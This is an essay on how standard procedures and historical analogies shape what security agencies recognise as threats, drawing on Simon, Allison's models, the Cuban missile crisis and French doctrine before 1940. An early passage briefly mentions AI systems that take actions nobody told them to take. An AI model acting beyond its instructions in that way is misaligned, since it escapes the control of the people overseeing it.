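# How Standard Procedures and Past Threats Shape What Security Agencies See, from Cuba to AI

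## How agencies recognize a threat: procedures, repertoires and precedents

Security agencies sort incoming reports into categories they created for earlier threats. Suppose a harbour police force learns that an unmanned boat has circled a fuel terminal twice and left. The incident form has four boxes: smuggling, illegal fishing, trespass and navigation hazard. Because a boat with nobody aboard is a hazard to shipping, the duty officer ticks the last box, and the report goes to the office that issues warnings to ships' captains, which doesn't handle sabotage. The officer has followed the rules, but the report doesn't reach the people who might have seen a threat to the terminal.

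Precedent-bound threat perception occurs when people in an agency recognize and classify a new danger by its likeness to dangers the agency already handles. Scholars of organizations attribute this to routines, while scholars of foreign policy more often attribute it to the memory of striking events, such as a lost war. Both explanations are relevant to dangers as different as Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and, in the 2020s, AI systems that take actions nobody told them to take. Neither explanation by itself shows that an agency misjudged a particular danger, since an existing category is often the right one.

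### Bounded rationality and search

The theory of routines starts from the limits of individual minds. Classical economics assumed a decision-maker who knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can compare them all on a single scale of value. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described how people choose when none of this holds. They have to search for alternatives and they foresee the consequences poorly, a condition Simon called bounded rationality. In his account, a person first forms an idea of how good an answer should be, then searches and stops at the first one that is good enough. He called this "satisficing", and the duty officer does it when reading down the form until a box fits well enough.

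Organizations help people cope with these limits by dividing the work among specialists and replacing large, vague goals with small, measurable ones. A side effect is that specialists can mistake their own department's goal for the goal of the whole. Simon saw this in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The two department heads seemed to agree on the purpose of the programme, and neither appeared to be trying to expand his department. Yet they quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a piece of green ground in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. They had no common measure for settling the dispute.

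James March and Simon gave routines a larger role in their 1958 book *Organizations*. They claimed, in a passage quoted in Starbuck's *Organizations as Action Generators* (1983), that a simple stimulus often sets off an elaborate programme of activity without a visible period of search or choice, and that such programmes govern most behaviour in organizations. Starbuck argues that many programmes need no stimulus at all, because a calendar or a job description is enough to start them. He extends the point to supermarkets and cocktail parties, which makes the term "programme" so broad that it excludes very little. The narrower claim is more useful for security agencies, since much of what they do on a given day was settled before that day's reports came in.

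When no existing programme fits, Richard Cyert and March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), organizations begin to search, but only because a problem forces them to. Staff look near the symptom and near what they are already doing. Because organizations also satisfice, the order of the search matters a great deal. An agency that starts with its existing procedures and stops at the first one that seems to cover the case may never ask whether the case is new.

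### The organizational process model

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, carried these ideas from the business firm to the state. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out three ways of explaining what a government does. The one that concerns routines is the organizational process model, or Model II, which treats government action as the output of large organizations following established routines. Its main propositions on the recognition of threats are these:

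- A government is a loose alliance of organizations, each responsible for a narrow set of problems. Leaders can disturb what the organizations do, but they cannot control it in detail.
- Each organization works through standard operating procedures, which are rules fixed in advance for handling a recurring type of situation.
- The procedures, plans and skills that an organization can carry out at a given time make up its repertoire. The repertoire is always limited, and nobody can alter a complex programme much in the middle of an event.
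- Organizations avoid estimating how probable various futures are. They settle on a few standard scenarios and prepare for those.
- Priorities, budgets and procedures change in small steps, so the best prediction of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.
- Large changes come only after a major crisis, when the procedures have undeniably failed, outsiders demand reform, and people committed to change replace important members of staff.

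Allison illustrates a standard scenario with the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, which in the 1960s designed its planes and trained its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft. Its more probable task, supporting ground troops at close range in Vietnam, had little effect on the scenario.

Allison presented all of this as tendencies, each needing a hedge such as "other things being equal". He compared them to early generalizations about solids, most but not all of which expand when heated. This caution is reasonable, but it means that one agency's quick or slow adaptation neither refutes nor confirms the model.

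Allison contrasted Model II with two other models. In Model I, which he called the rational policy model and later writers call the rational actor model, the nation is treated as a single person who picks the best means to its ends. In Model III, the bureaucratic or governmental politics model, an action results from bargaining among officials with different posts and different aims. Allison imagined someone watching chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. The observer would naturally assume that one player was following a plan to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a group of semi-independent organizations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or the moves might suggest several players who share the pieces and bargain over each move, so that black loses a knight because one of them wanted to strengthen a rook's position.

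The American failure to anticipate the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor shows how far the readings can differ. Drawing on Roberta Wohlstetter's history, Allison listed the information that Admiral Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, had received by 7 December 1941, including a war warning, deciphered orders to Japanese embassies to destroy their code machines and secret papers, and word from the FBI that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A Model I analyst who assumed competence would expect the fleet to be out of harbour, aircraft to be patrolling over the island, the warning centre to be staffed and the Army to have been alerted. None of this had happened, and the Navy did almost exactly the same things on 7 December as on the 6th. Allison took this as evidence that it was following routine. The evidence is suggestive, but a commander who had thought hard and concluded that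 the attack would come elsewhere might also have kept to the daily schedule.

### Where precedent can bind

Precedent can limit how an agency looks for signs of danger, how it classifies the ones it finds, and how it responds to them. The kind of evidence differs for each.

The work people already do shapes what they look for. DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested this in 1958 by giving executives the same written case about a company and asking what its main problem was. Simon reported that sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. An agency can build the same selectiveness into its staffing. In March 1940, General George Marshall asked for a branch of US Army intelligence that would evaluate information. According to Allison, the intelligence staff grew, but most of the new people joined the existing espionage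 programme, and at the end of 1941 Army intelligence still worked almost entirely on subversion.

An organization can misclassify a threat even when it has seen the signs. The clearest example is a business, the Swedish manufacturer Facit, which made some of the best and cheapest mechanical calculators in the world and employed 14,000 people by 1970. Some of its engineers and junior managers knew that electronic calculators were coming, and a subsidiary had designed some. But Starbuck found that the top managers classified the new machines as a "competitive threat", a category they had used for years, and the approved response to a competitive threat was gradual, planned improvement of the existing product. Demand for mechanical calculators then collapsed. Facit closed its typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator plants, although customers wanted at least three times as many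 typewriters as it could make. The category covered almost any bad news, so it gave nobody a reason to reconsider. Starbuck was writing after the collapse, and it is easier to judge a firm that has lost its market than to judge most security agencies. Still, the case shows that people inside an organization can have the right information without changing what the organization does. In her work on American nuclear planners and fire damage, the sociologist Lynn Eden later used the term "organizational frame" for an organization's settled view of which problems to solve and what counts as a solution.

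An agency may also lack a suitable response even when its people have read the danger correctly. When Tsar Nicholas considered mobilizing against his neighbours in 1914, the Russian army could offer him only full mobilization or none. Allison argues that partial mobilization, whatever its diplomatic merits, was not in the army's repertoire. In the Philippines in 1941, American forces had nine hours' warning of the Japanese air attack. General MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers to a safer field after the war warning of 27 November, but they had not moved. The Army had instead kept reinforcing the island, a task it already knew how to carry out.

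These points are worth distinguishing because a repair at one may do nothing at the others. The harbour police could add a fifth box to the form, marked "possible sabotage". If the force has no boat crew on duty at night, the reports will be better labelled, but there will still be no police boat near the terminal.

### What routines are good for

Agencies have good reasons to rely on routines. Allison compares an agency to a football team. Eleven players cannot each do what seems necessary at the moment, and the quarterback has no time to instruct them one by one, so he calls a play they have all rehearsed. Rehearsal makes action faster and better coordinated. It also makes it more reliable, because ordinary staff can handle case after case without much thought. Allison argues that appropriate procedures produce better average performance over the whole range of cases than staff with the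 same talent and time would achieve by treating each case afresh. Routines do worse in unusual cases, which are the ones historians and commissions of inquiry study, so a record of famous failures gives a poor idea of how well the routines worked on ordinary days.

Routines also preserve what people have learned after those people leave. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as turning inferences from their history into routines, which pass the lessons on to newcomers who did not live through the events. Because the routines do not include the history itself, a clerk may apply a rule for twenty years without knowing which accident produced it, and so have trouble noticing when the conditions behind it no longer exist.

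Practice adds a further pull towards the old procedure. Research on aircraft factories, beginning in the 1930s, found that the labour cost of building an airframe fell with the number already built, roughly according to the formula

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the cost of the first airframe, C_n the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. The formula describes production, but the same logic applies to any procedure that staff get better at by using it. Take some invented numbers. An old procedure cost 100 hours of work the first time, a is 0.32, and the agency has now used the procedure 1,000 times, so that each use costs about 11 hours. A new procedure is twice as good in the sense that it starts at 50 hours and improves at the same rate. On the day of the comparison the old procedure wins easily, 11 hours to 50. The agency would have to use the new one about 115 times before it became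 the cheaper of the two, and a manager who judges by results will probably stop long before then.

Levitt and March call this a competency trap. They add that organizations are less likely to stay in one when the new procedure is much better, or when staff learn it quickly. Learning it quickly can be hard in security agencies, because the danger that calls for the new procedure may be rare, and staff then get hardly any practice with it outside exercises.

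### Fighting the last war

The saying that generals always fight the last war is a different claim, about what leaders learn from vivid events. Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* places it within the wider question of whether political leaders learn from history and whether the lessons change their decisions. His leading example is Munich, where Britain and France agreed in 1938 to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Many people later concluded that concessions to an aggressor only bring on a larger war. Harry Truman invoked Munich over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy over the missiles in Cuba.

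The historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that policy-makers tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and look no further, which is very close to satisficing in a search through past events. Robert Jervis's 1976 book on misperception explains why some analogies come to mind readily. According to the study notes in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki's *Robert Jervis, Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he held that personal and generational history shapes how decision-makers see the world. Yuen Foong Khong, writing in 1992 about the American decisions to fight in Vietnam, described how an analogy, once adopted, helps leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and rate the options. One course of action can therefore look better than another before anyone has examined it on its merits.

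Some psychological evidence supports all three. Levitt and March summarize evidence that people overestimate the probability of events that actually happened, and of recent or striking events. They also cite evidence that people pay too little attention to sample size, so people may draw too much from a single case, such as a lost war.

A historical analogy and a standard operating procedure can produce the same mistake, but they leave different evidence. People who rely on an analogy, usually senior officials, tend to mention it in speeches and memoranda to persuade others. A procedure is built into manuals, forms, budgets and training schedules, and it remains in effect whether or not anyone remembers where it came from. The two explanations also predict different responses to a shock. If vivid events drive perception, an agency should change sharply afterwards and focus on similar threats.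 If routine drives it, the agency should carry on much as before and spend new money on old programmes, as happened in Marshall's intelligence staff.

The memory of a past threat can also turn into a standard procedure. Allison's model allows for dramatic change after a crisis, and the resulting reforms are themselves procedures. The people who write them remember the crisis, but twenty years later their successors follow the procedures without that memory.

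### Testing a case

Nearly every action of a government resembles something that the same government did before, so Model II is easy to illustrate. Allison (1969) warns in a note to the journal version, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that his accounts of the blockade of Cuba mainly generate hypotheses and do not test them. A test needs the same questions for every case, whether the danger is a missile, a virus or an AI system: what the agency built the routine for, what signs of the new danger reached it, how the staff categorized them, and what the agency then did or failed to do. The answers establish that the agency used an old category. They do not yet establish that the category caused the result, because at least four other explanations may account for it.

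The agency may have lacked the information. If nobody had seen the boat near the terminal, the design of the form would not have mattered. This explanation is harder to separate from precedent than it looks, since an agency may lack information because its routines never called for it. It helps to know whether the sign had reached anyone in government at the time, and whether the agency could have collected it at a reasonable cost.

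The agency may have set its priorities deliberately. A harbour chief with six officers on the night shift may have considered sabotage, judged it unlikely, and assigned the officers to look for smuggling. Model I describes this kind of choice, which may have been sensible even if the terminal later burns. Such a choice should leave some record in which a person names the danger and ranks it below another.

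Someone may have chosen the label to serve a political interest. The terminal's owner, for example, might prefer "navigation hazard" because a report of sabotage would close the site for a week. Simon acknowledged that self-interest and the drive for power can influence how people formulate a problem, and such motives are central to Model III. Politics is the better explanation if the label changes when the interests change, but routine becomes more plausible if people with opposed interests all choose the same label.

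Finally, the old category may have been correct. If the boat had merely drifted away from a survey crew, it was a "navigation hazard", and warning captains was the right response. The outcome alone cannot settle this, because a sound judgement can end badly. The test is whether another category, available at the time and supported by the evidence then in hand, would have led to a better response.

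Precedent is most plausible as an explanation when the agency had received the signs, nobody had weighed the danger and set it aside, the label brought no particular advantage to those who chose it, and a different label would have changed what the agency did. Few cases are likely to meet all four conditions cleanly. The explanations also overlap over time, because a priority that officials chose deliberately in one decade can become a procedure that their successors follow without knowing anyone chose it.

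## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet ballistic-missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Missiles there could carry nuclear warheads to Washington. President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

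Allison chose the crisis partly because it seems a poor fit for a theory of routines. A small group of leaders, who knew that a mistake could mean nuclear war, argued for days about what to do. Model I describes that kind of decision best, so signs of routine here should be stronger evidence than they would be in everyday government work. For *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the crisis, Allison worked in the 1960s from the public record and interviews. Historians have since obtained Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings and much Soviet material, and Allison rewrote the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. Some of his best-known examples have held up poorly against the newer evidence.

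### Secret shipments, visible sites

Soviet planners took great care to hide the operation. According to Heitchue (2022), they sent no messages about it, even in code, and a few senior officials carried every document by hand. They named it Anadyr, after a town in the far northeast of Siberia, so that their own people would expect an exercise in the Arctic. But in Cuba, crews built air-defence and missile sites in the open, in layouts that American analysts already knew from photographs of the Soviet Union.

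The Americans learned a great deal from the familiar layouts. At each of two sites near Guanajay, outside Havana, they could see four launchers and two blockhouses under construction, but no missiles or support equipment. According to an evaluation in the State Department's published records, the sites were probably for a missile with a range of 2,200 nautical miles, because they closely resembled Soviet test and deployment sites for that weapon.

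In his 1971 book, Allison explained the contrast by the division of labour. The Soviet intelligence services handled the shipping, and concealment was routine for them. Once ashore, the cargo passed to air-defence units and missile crews who had built such sites only in the Soviet Union, where closed territory made camouflage largely unnecessary. They built the sites in Cuba the same way.

The shared layout is weak evidence for this, since a good design would work in both the Soviet Union and Cuba. Bendor and Hammond (1992) allow in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Soviet engineers may have had sound reasons for their usual layout. The lack of early camouflage is better evidence. Nets are cheap, and the crews started covering equipment after the Americans had found it, so neither cost nor engineering can explain why they had done so little before.

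Soviet sources have since complicated the story. A delegation that visited Cuba in the early summer of 1962 included Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who reported that the missiles could be hidden among the palm trees. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of Anadyr, scorned this advice in his 1994 memoir. A launch site needs roads, concrete, cables and vehicles, and no palm grove would hide them. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who described newly opened Russian military documents in 2023, likewise reported that the palms there stood too far apart to conceal anything. Biryuzov had therefore considered concealment but misjudged it, which is a different failure from the one Allison inferred. Allison's account of the construction crews still seems plausible, but it omits Biryuzov's advice.

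### The September estimate

American officials had been watching the build-up since late July, when Soviet ships began arriving in unusual numbers. On 29 August a U-2 photographed launch sites for the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Kennedy had already ordered several measures on 23 August, including a study of what it would mean if Moscow placed missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States, according to Lehman (1962), *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written a month after such missiles were discovered. The study, dated 31 August, concluded that anti-aircraft missiles were the most probable Soviet activity.

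On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board, which represented all the intelligence agencies, approved the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The paper judged that the Soviet Union was strengthening Fidel Castro's government against an American attack, and that Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. It judged that medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but that a submarine base was more likely. Either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown before.

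The estimate's conclusions rest at least as much on the risk to Moscow as on past Soviet practice. A cable of 18 September, which the archive lists as *Telegram 77871 from McCone* although it reads as a reply to him, gives the danger of American intervention as the reason for thinking the missiles unlikely. Later writers often summarize the argument as a claim that Moscow had never placed such missiles abroad, which is not quite what the conclusions say and would have been false. In 1959 the Soviet army briefly stationed nuclear-armed medium-range missiles in East Germany, as the historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin later documented. That precedent might not have changed the estimate much, since Soviet divisions already garrisoned East Germany, while Cuba lay ninety miles from Florida.

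Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He wrote that his analysts, lacking direct evidence, had turned to "precedents in Soviet foreign policy". They looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Cuba, assumed that Moscow understood the anger, and concluded that Khrushchev would not take the chance. Kent summarized that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He openly admitted that they had reasoned from precedent, but the precedents concerned an opponent's conduct, and no form or manual required the analysts to rely on them.

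Missing information accounts for a large part of the error. The CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from human observers and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made people stop and think, and none had arrived by 19 September. One agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but agent reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, so this one is unlikely to have arrived before the 21st. According to Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, the CIA distributed the first credible report of possible missiles that day, and also distributed a senior Cuban's boast that his side had "everything including atomic weapons". Allison, who knew these transmission times, called the estimate reasonable and defensible.

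John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. On 10 August he told officials that the United States had to face the possibility of medium-range missiles in Cuba, which Moscow could justify by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. He raised it again on 21 August. He then went on leave, first to the West Coast and from 30 August to the French Riviera, and returned on 23 September. The CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* includes ten cables between him and his deputy, General Marshall Carter, from 12 to 20 September. In the last, McCone asked for another careful look at the conclusion about missiles, because a base in Cuba would strengthen Moscow's bargaining position elsewhere so much that it might accept an unexpected risk.

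McCone's dissent counts against the claim that the CIA could not see the danger. Its director had warned of it, and the analysts had considered it but judged other possibilities more likely, which is closer to a deliberate judgement than to unthinking routine. McCone had no direct evidence either, and if Khrushchev had sent only anti-aircraft missiles, few people would now remember McCone's cables.

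Routine probably mattered more in the three weeks after the estimate. Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, each with eight or more stages of drafting and review, while a separate staff sent out about ten thousand items of current intelligence. To reopen an estimate, the office wanted an important subject and firm evidence of a significant departure from what it had written before. No single September report met that test. Kent maintained that the reports would have justified only softer wording and a sentence or two about a new uncertainty, and that they reached policy-makers through the other staff anyway. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that two or three of them should have made people stop. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observes that Kent himself had described many of the traps analysts fall into, and concludes that knowing about them is not enough to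 avoid them.

### Who would fly the U-2

No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, and Allison concentrated on the last ten days of that 39-day gap. On 4 October officials decided that they needed pictures of the west. The Defense Department then argued that the Air Force should take over and the pilot should be a uniformed officer, since the new anti-aircraft missiles might bring a plane down. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s had better protection. Meanwhile the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. On 9 October a committee approved a flight over San Cristóbal with an Air Force pilot. The CIA and the military argued further, and Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's version of the plane. Allison saw the dispute as a fight over bureaucratic territory, nearly inevitable because the job fell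 between two jurisdictions.

The quarrel cannot explain the 29 days before it. According to Lehman's review, the CIA's staff had recommended in July continuing the existing two flights a month, partly because earlier missions had disproved recurring reports of submarines and missile bases in Cuba. The staff wrote that they most needed evidence of SA-2s or MiG-21 fighters. Precedent affected what they looked for, because after a string of false alarms they had learned to discount reports that would later turn out to matter. Weather also delayed the second August flight by nine days.

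On 10 September, after the discovery of the SA-2s, senior officials met at the White House to review the flights. The intelligence historian Max Holland argued in a 2005 article that this meeting opened what he called the photo gap. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and another had been lost over China on 9 September. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared another incident, and the officials replaced long flights across Cuba with short dashes and coastal flights that avoided the known missile batteries. Holland attributes the gap to political caution at the top, which explains far more of it than the lower-level rivalry that Allison emphasizes.

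Historians who rely on an agency's review of its own work are partly relying on what the agency thought it safe to write. In a covering note to the CIA's review, Lehman drew his superior's attention to an attempt "to write around the President's role" in one part, and asked whether a paper leaving the CIA should discuss the agency's differences with military intelligence at all.

### The air strike and the blockade

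After seeing the photographs, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners instead started from an existing plan for large-scale action against Cuba and proposed attacking the missile sites, storage depots and airports. They added the artillery batteries opposite the American naval base at Guantánamo to satisfy the Navy. The attack would take at least 500 sorties. On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked again about a small strike, and General Walter Sweeney of Tactical Air Command told him that it could be no more than 90 per cent effective.

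Allison traced part of the problem to the American manuals' classification of the Soviet missiles as "mobile". Planners assumed that crews might move them before the bombers came, so they allowed for extensive bombing. In the second week someone checked and found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. The planners reclassified the missiles as "movable", and the small strike became an option again. This is the clearest example in the case of an old category limiting what leaders thought they could do.

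Recordings of the White House meetings complicate the earlier account of why a narrow air strike was rejected. They show that the advisers discussed such a strike from the first day, and that the military chiefs openly argued against it because surviving missiles and aircraft could be used to retaliate. Their caution was well founded. American reconnaissance had located 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba, and the planners did not know that Soviet forces had also brought dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. A manual may have exaggerated how fast the missiles could be moved, but a small strike would very likely have missed some of them.

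The memory of World War II also influenced the choice. One of the main arguments against bombing was that the United States could not carry out "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The advisers made this comparison openly to one another, as people who argue from analogy usually do, and needed no written procedure to prompt it.

The blockade raised the question of who controlled the Navy. The Navy had its own detailed plan, and Kennedy was firm about giving Khrushchev time to think. On Tuesday 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested intercepting Soviet ships closer to Cuba, and according to several insiders Kennedy overruled the Navy and ordered the change. Allison concluded that the Navy had not moved the line. A boarding party had stopped the freighter *Marucla* 180 miles northeast of Nassau on the morning of 26 October, after a destroyer had trailed her since about 10:30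 the night before. He calculated that the destroyer must have started from the Navy's original arc, some 500 miles out. He also concluded that Kennedy had probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through to make up for the Navy's not moving the line.

Allison's account of a clash between the Navy and the president was ingenious but probably wrong. He had inferred it from a ship's position and some contradictory press reports. Scholars who later worked from the Navy's records, Dan Caldwell in 1978 and Joseph Bouchard in *Command in Crisis* (1991), did not find that the Navy had disobeyed the president. The journalist Michael Dobbs corrected another famous story, that Soviet ships stopped at the blockade line on 24 October. He reconstructed the ships' movements for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that they had turned back the day before, hundreds of miles away.

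Allison also accepted the story that Kennedy had ordered the American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey before the crisis. If Kennedy had, their presence there in October would be a striking case of officials ignoring a president. Historians have since found a request to study their removal but no firm order. They have also learned that Robert Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador on 27 October that the missiles would be removed.

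Some of the material on the Navy is better supported. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's command centre to ask how it would make the first interception, whether there were Russian speakers on board, and what would happen if a captain refused to answer. Admiral George Anderson waved the regulations at him and said, "It's all in there." This account comes from a journalist's 1966 book, and Anderson later disputed parts of it, but nobody disputes that the Navy had a procedure or that McNamara wanted to know what was in it.

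The best evidence for Model II came from events that the advisers were not watching. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described how the Air Force launched a long-range missile from California on 26 October because a test was scheduled, while crews at the same base were preparing other missiles for war. The next day, a U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over Siberia. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the alert procedure required it. No leader had chosen either event, and no one had thought to cancel the missile test or the air-sampling flight.

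### Does Model II follow from its assumptions?

Bendor and Hammond mostly examined the logic of Allison's argument rather than the history. They thought the chapters on routines were among his strongest, but they could not determine exactly what Model II assumed. A model of policy-making needs assumptions about whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Model II has several decision-makers of limited rationality, but its assumption about goals is inconsistent. Allison writes in some places as if organizations merely had trouble coordinating and in others as if they were fighting over territory. The difference matters for explaining the U-2 delay. A clear rule about who flies would have ended the delay if the CIA and the Air Force both just wanted the pictures, but if each wanted the mission for itself, they would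 have fought over the rule.

Many of Allison's propositions are, in their view, only loosely related to his starting points. From the premise that people use simple rules, he moves to the claim that organizations behave in simple and predictable ways. Bendor and Hammond give six ways in which that step can fail. The most striking uses a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

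x_(t+1) = k × x_t × (1 − x_t)

With k at 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293. They keep jumping and never settle. Someone who saw only the numbers would think they were random, although a fixed one-line rule produces them.

A rule need not be so exotic. Imagine an official with two methods, one that works with probability p and one that works less often, with probability q. She becomes more inclined to use a method after each success and less inclined after each failure. If she adjusts in this steady, proportional way, she will use the better method in the long run for only this share of the time:

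(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

If the two methods work 80 and 60 per cent of the time, an official following the simple rule uses the better one two thirds of the time. A perfectly rational official would always use the better one, so the simple rule produces more complicated behaviour here than perfect rationality would.

Their other examples involve less arithmetic. A fixed procedure for disaster relief produces irregular behaviour because disasters are irregular. A few rules can combine in a vast number of ways, as they do in chess, so chess is an odd metaphor for how little choice leaders have. A rule at the top can generate new rules below it. For example, a department that always spends a tenth of its budget on research will keep acquiring new weapons, each with its own procedures. An agency with thousands of rules may have several that fit the same case, so an observer who knows them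 all may still not know which one the staff will apply. This last objection is probably the most serious for a theory of threat recognition, because predicting which rule an agency will follow is much harder than showing afterwards that it followed one.

They also argue that Allison had turned his own sources upside down. Simon had treated organizations as a remedy for the limits of individual minds. Staff can work on all the parts of a problem at once, which no individual can do, and they can become experts. They can also duplicate work on purpose, as the US Navy did when it set several teams to develop the same key part of the Polaris missile. If each of n independent teams has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

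1 − (1 − p)^n

If four teams work independently and each has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 per cent. Allison's Cuban chapter, by contrast, is almost entirely about bureaucracies getting in a president's way. Bendor and Hammond suspect that this emphasis came from the order of the book, which starts with the perfectly rational actor of Model I. Any organization is disappointing compared with that actor. Organizations look more impressive when compared with one overworked official trying to find missiles in Cuba with no procedures for flying planes, developing film or questioning refugees.

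The Cuban case supports the view that specialists notice what generalists miss, but it also shows that their expertise can make a clue look ordinary. Shipping specialists noticed that two Soviet timber ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, and inferred that the cargo must be bulky and light. No generalist would have seen this clue, which the specialists entered in the catalogue of shipping intelligence. But they also knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, and Allison writes that the facts carried no special signal to people who knew this.

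A surprise doesn't require a bureaucratic explanation either. In one of their illustrations, the United States chooses between close and casual inspection while Moscow chooses whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worth 1 to the Americans if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, since it is costly. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. Moscow wants to install missiles only if the inspection is casual. Neither side can settle on one course, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium, Moscow installs missiles with a probability of 0.6, which gives both kinds of inspection an expected value of 0.2 to the Americans. The payoffs are invented, but the game shows that two perfectly rational governments could still surprise each other. If so, Allison was too quick to judge Model I inadequate.

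In *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), David Welch complained that scholars had cited Allison's models far more often than they had tested them. He found little support for the strong version of Model II, in which routines dictate what leaders can do, though he thought the study of organizations more promising than the study of bureaucratic bargaining. His finding fits the cases of the blockade line and the Jupiters, where the evidence of defiance weakened as the documents came out.

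In the 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow partly conceded several of these points. They renamed Model II the model of organizational behaviour and paid more attention to what organizations make possible and to the cultures that develop inside them. They also widened Model I to allow for actors with limited information and particular beliefs. The revised models are easier to defend, but a model that covers both how organizations help and how they hinder is also harder to prove wrong.

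The best reply to Bendor and Hammond accepts that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and claims only that standard procedures still limit what a government can do. Bendor and Hammond say they are not claiming that any real agency uses the rules in their examples. Archival research would have to establish how predictably a navy behaves in a crisis, and military staffs work hard to make it predictable. Complicated behaviour can also be unsuitable. A chess player has more possible games than anyone could ever play, but a bishop that starts on a white square will never attack a black one. Similarly, Kennedy could combine ships, planes and messages in any number of ways in October 1962, but he could not have a force trained and equipped that week for an attack nobody had planned.

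On this narrower reading, two of Model II's claims still hold. The first is that leaders acting at short notice choose among things that organizations already know how to do, and the air-strike planning supports this even after the corrections. The second is that routines continue unless somebody stops them, and Sagan's evidence for this is better than anything Allison had. The case gives much weaker support to the idea that routine decides what an agency can recognize. The analysts had thought of missiles in Cuba before there were any to see, and they were wrong mainly about what Khrushchev would do.

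## French defence planning and the defeat of 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. Three days later German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, a French town near the Belgian border, and on 20 May they reached the English Channel, trapping the best French and British divisions to the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The French army had spent twenty years preparing for a German attack, and the popular explanation for its defeat is that it had prepared for a repeat of the First World War.

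Most senior French commanders had fought in the First World War, and the army had based its regulations, forts and timetables on their experience. Memory and routine therefore led commanders toward the same decisions. This is why France is the favourite example of "fighting the last war", and also why it is hard to tell what each contributed to the defeat.

### Methodical battle

In August 1914 French infantry attacked in masses, often without reconnaissance or artillery support, and suffered terrible losses. About 1.4 million French soldiers died over the whole war. Most officers concluded that infantry could not advance until artillery had dealt with the machine guns. Philippe Pétain, who had taken command in 1917 after failed offensives and mutinies, in 1921 put that conclusion into a provisional instruction for large units. Soldiers and historians call the doctrine methodical battle.

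Under French doctrine, a division attacked by timetable. Senior commanders drew lines on the map in advance and kept control of the guns. The artillery shelled the first stretch of ground, then the infantry and its supporting tanks moved forward a kilometre or two and stopped at the next line. They waited while the gunners shifted their fire, then advanced again. After four or five kilometres the attack paused so that the guns could move. In defence, the army tried to hold an unbroken front. If the enemy got through, reserves first sealed the gap (*colmater*) and counter-attacked only afterwards. Passmore (2026), in *Au contact. French tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts*, describes the underlying belief that artillery conquered ground and infantry merely occupied it.

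The doctrine suited an army of conscripts and reservists, since a man who had not held a rifle for years could still follow a timetable. It also needed few radios. According to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*, the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. The doctrine may explain this low spending, which in turn helped to preserve the doctrine because officers without radios had to settle nearly everything beforehand.

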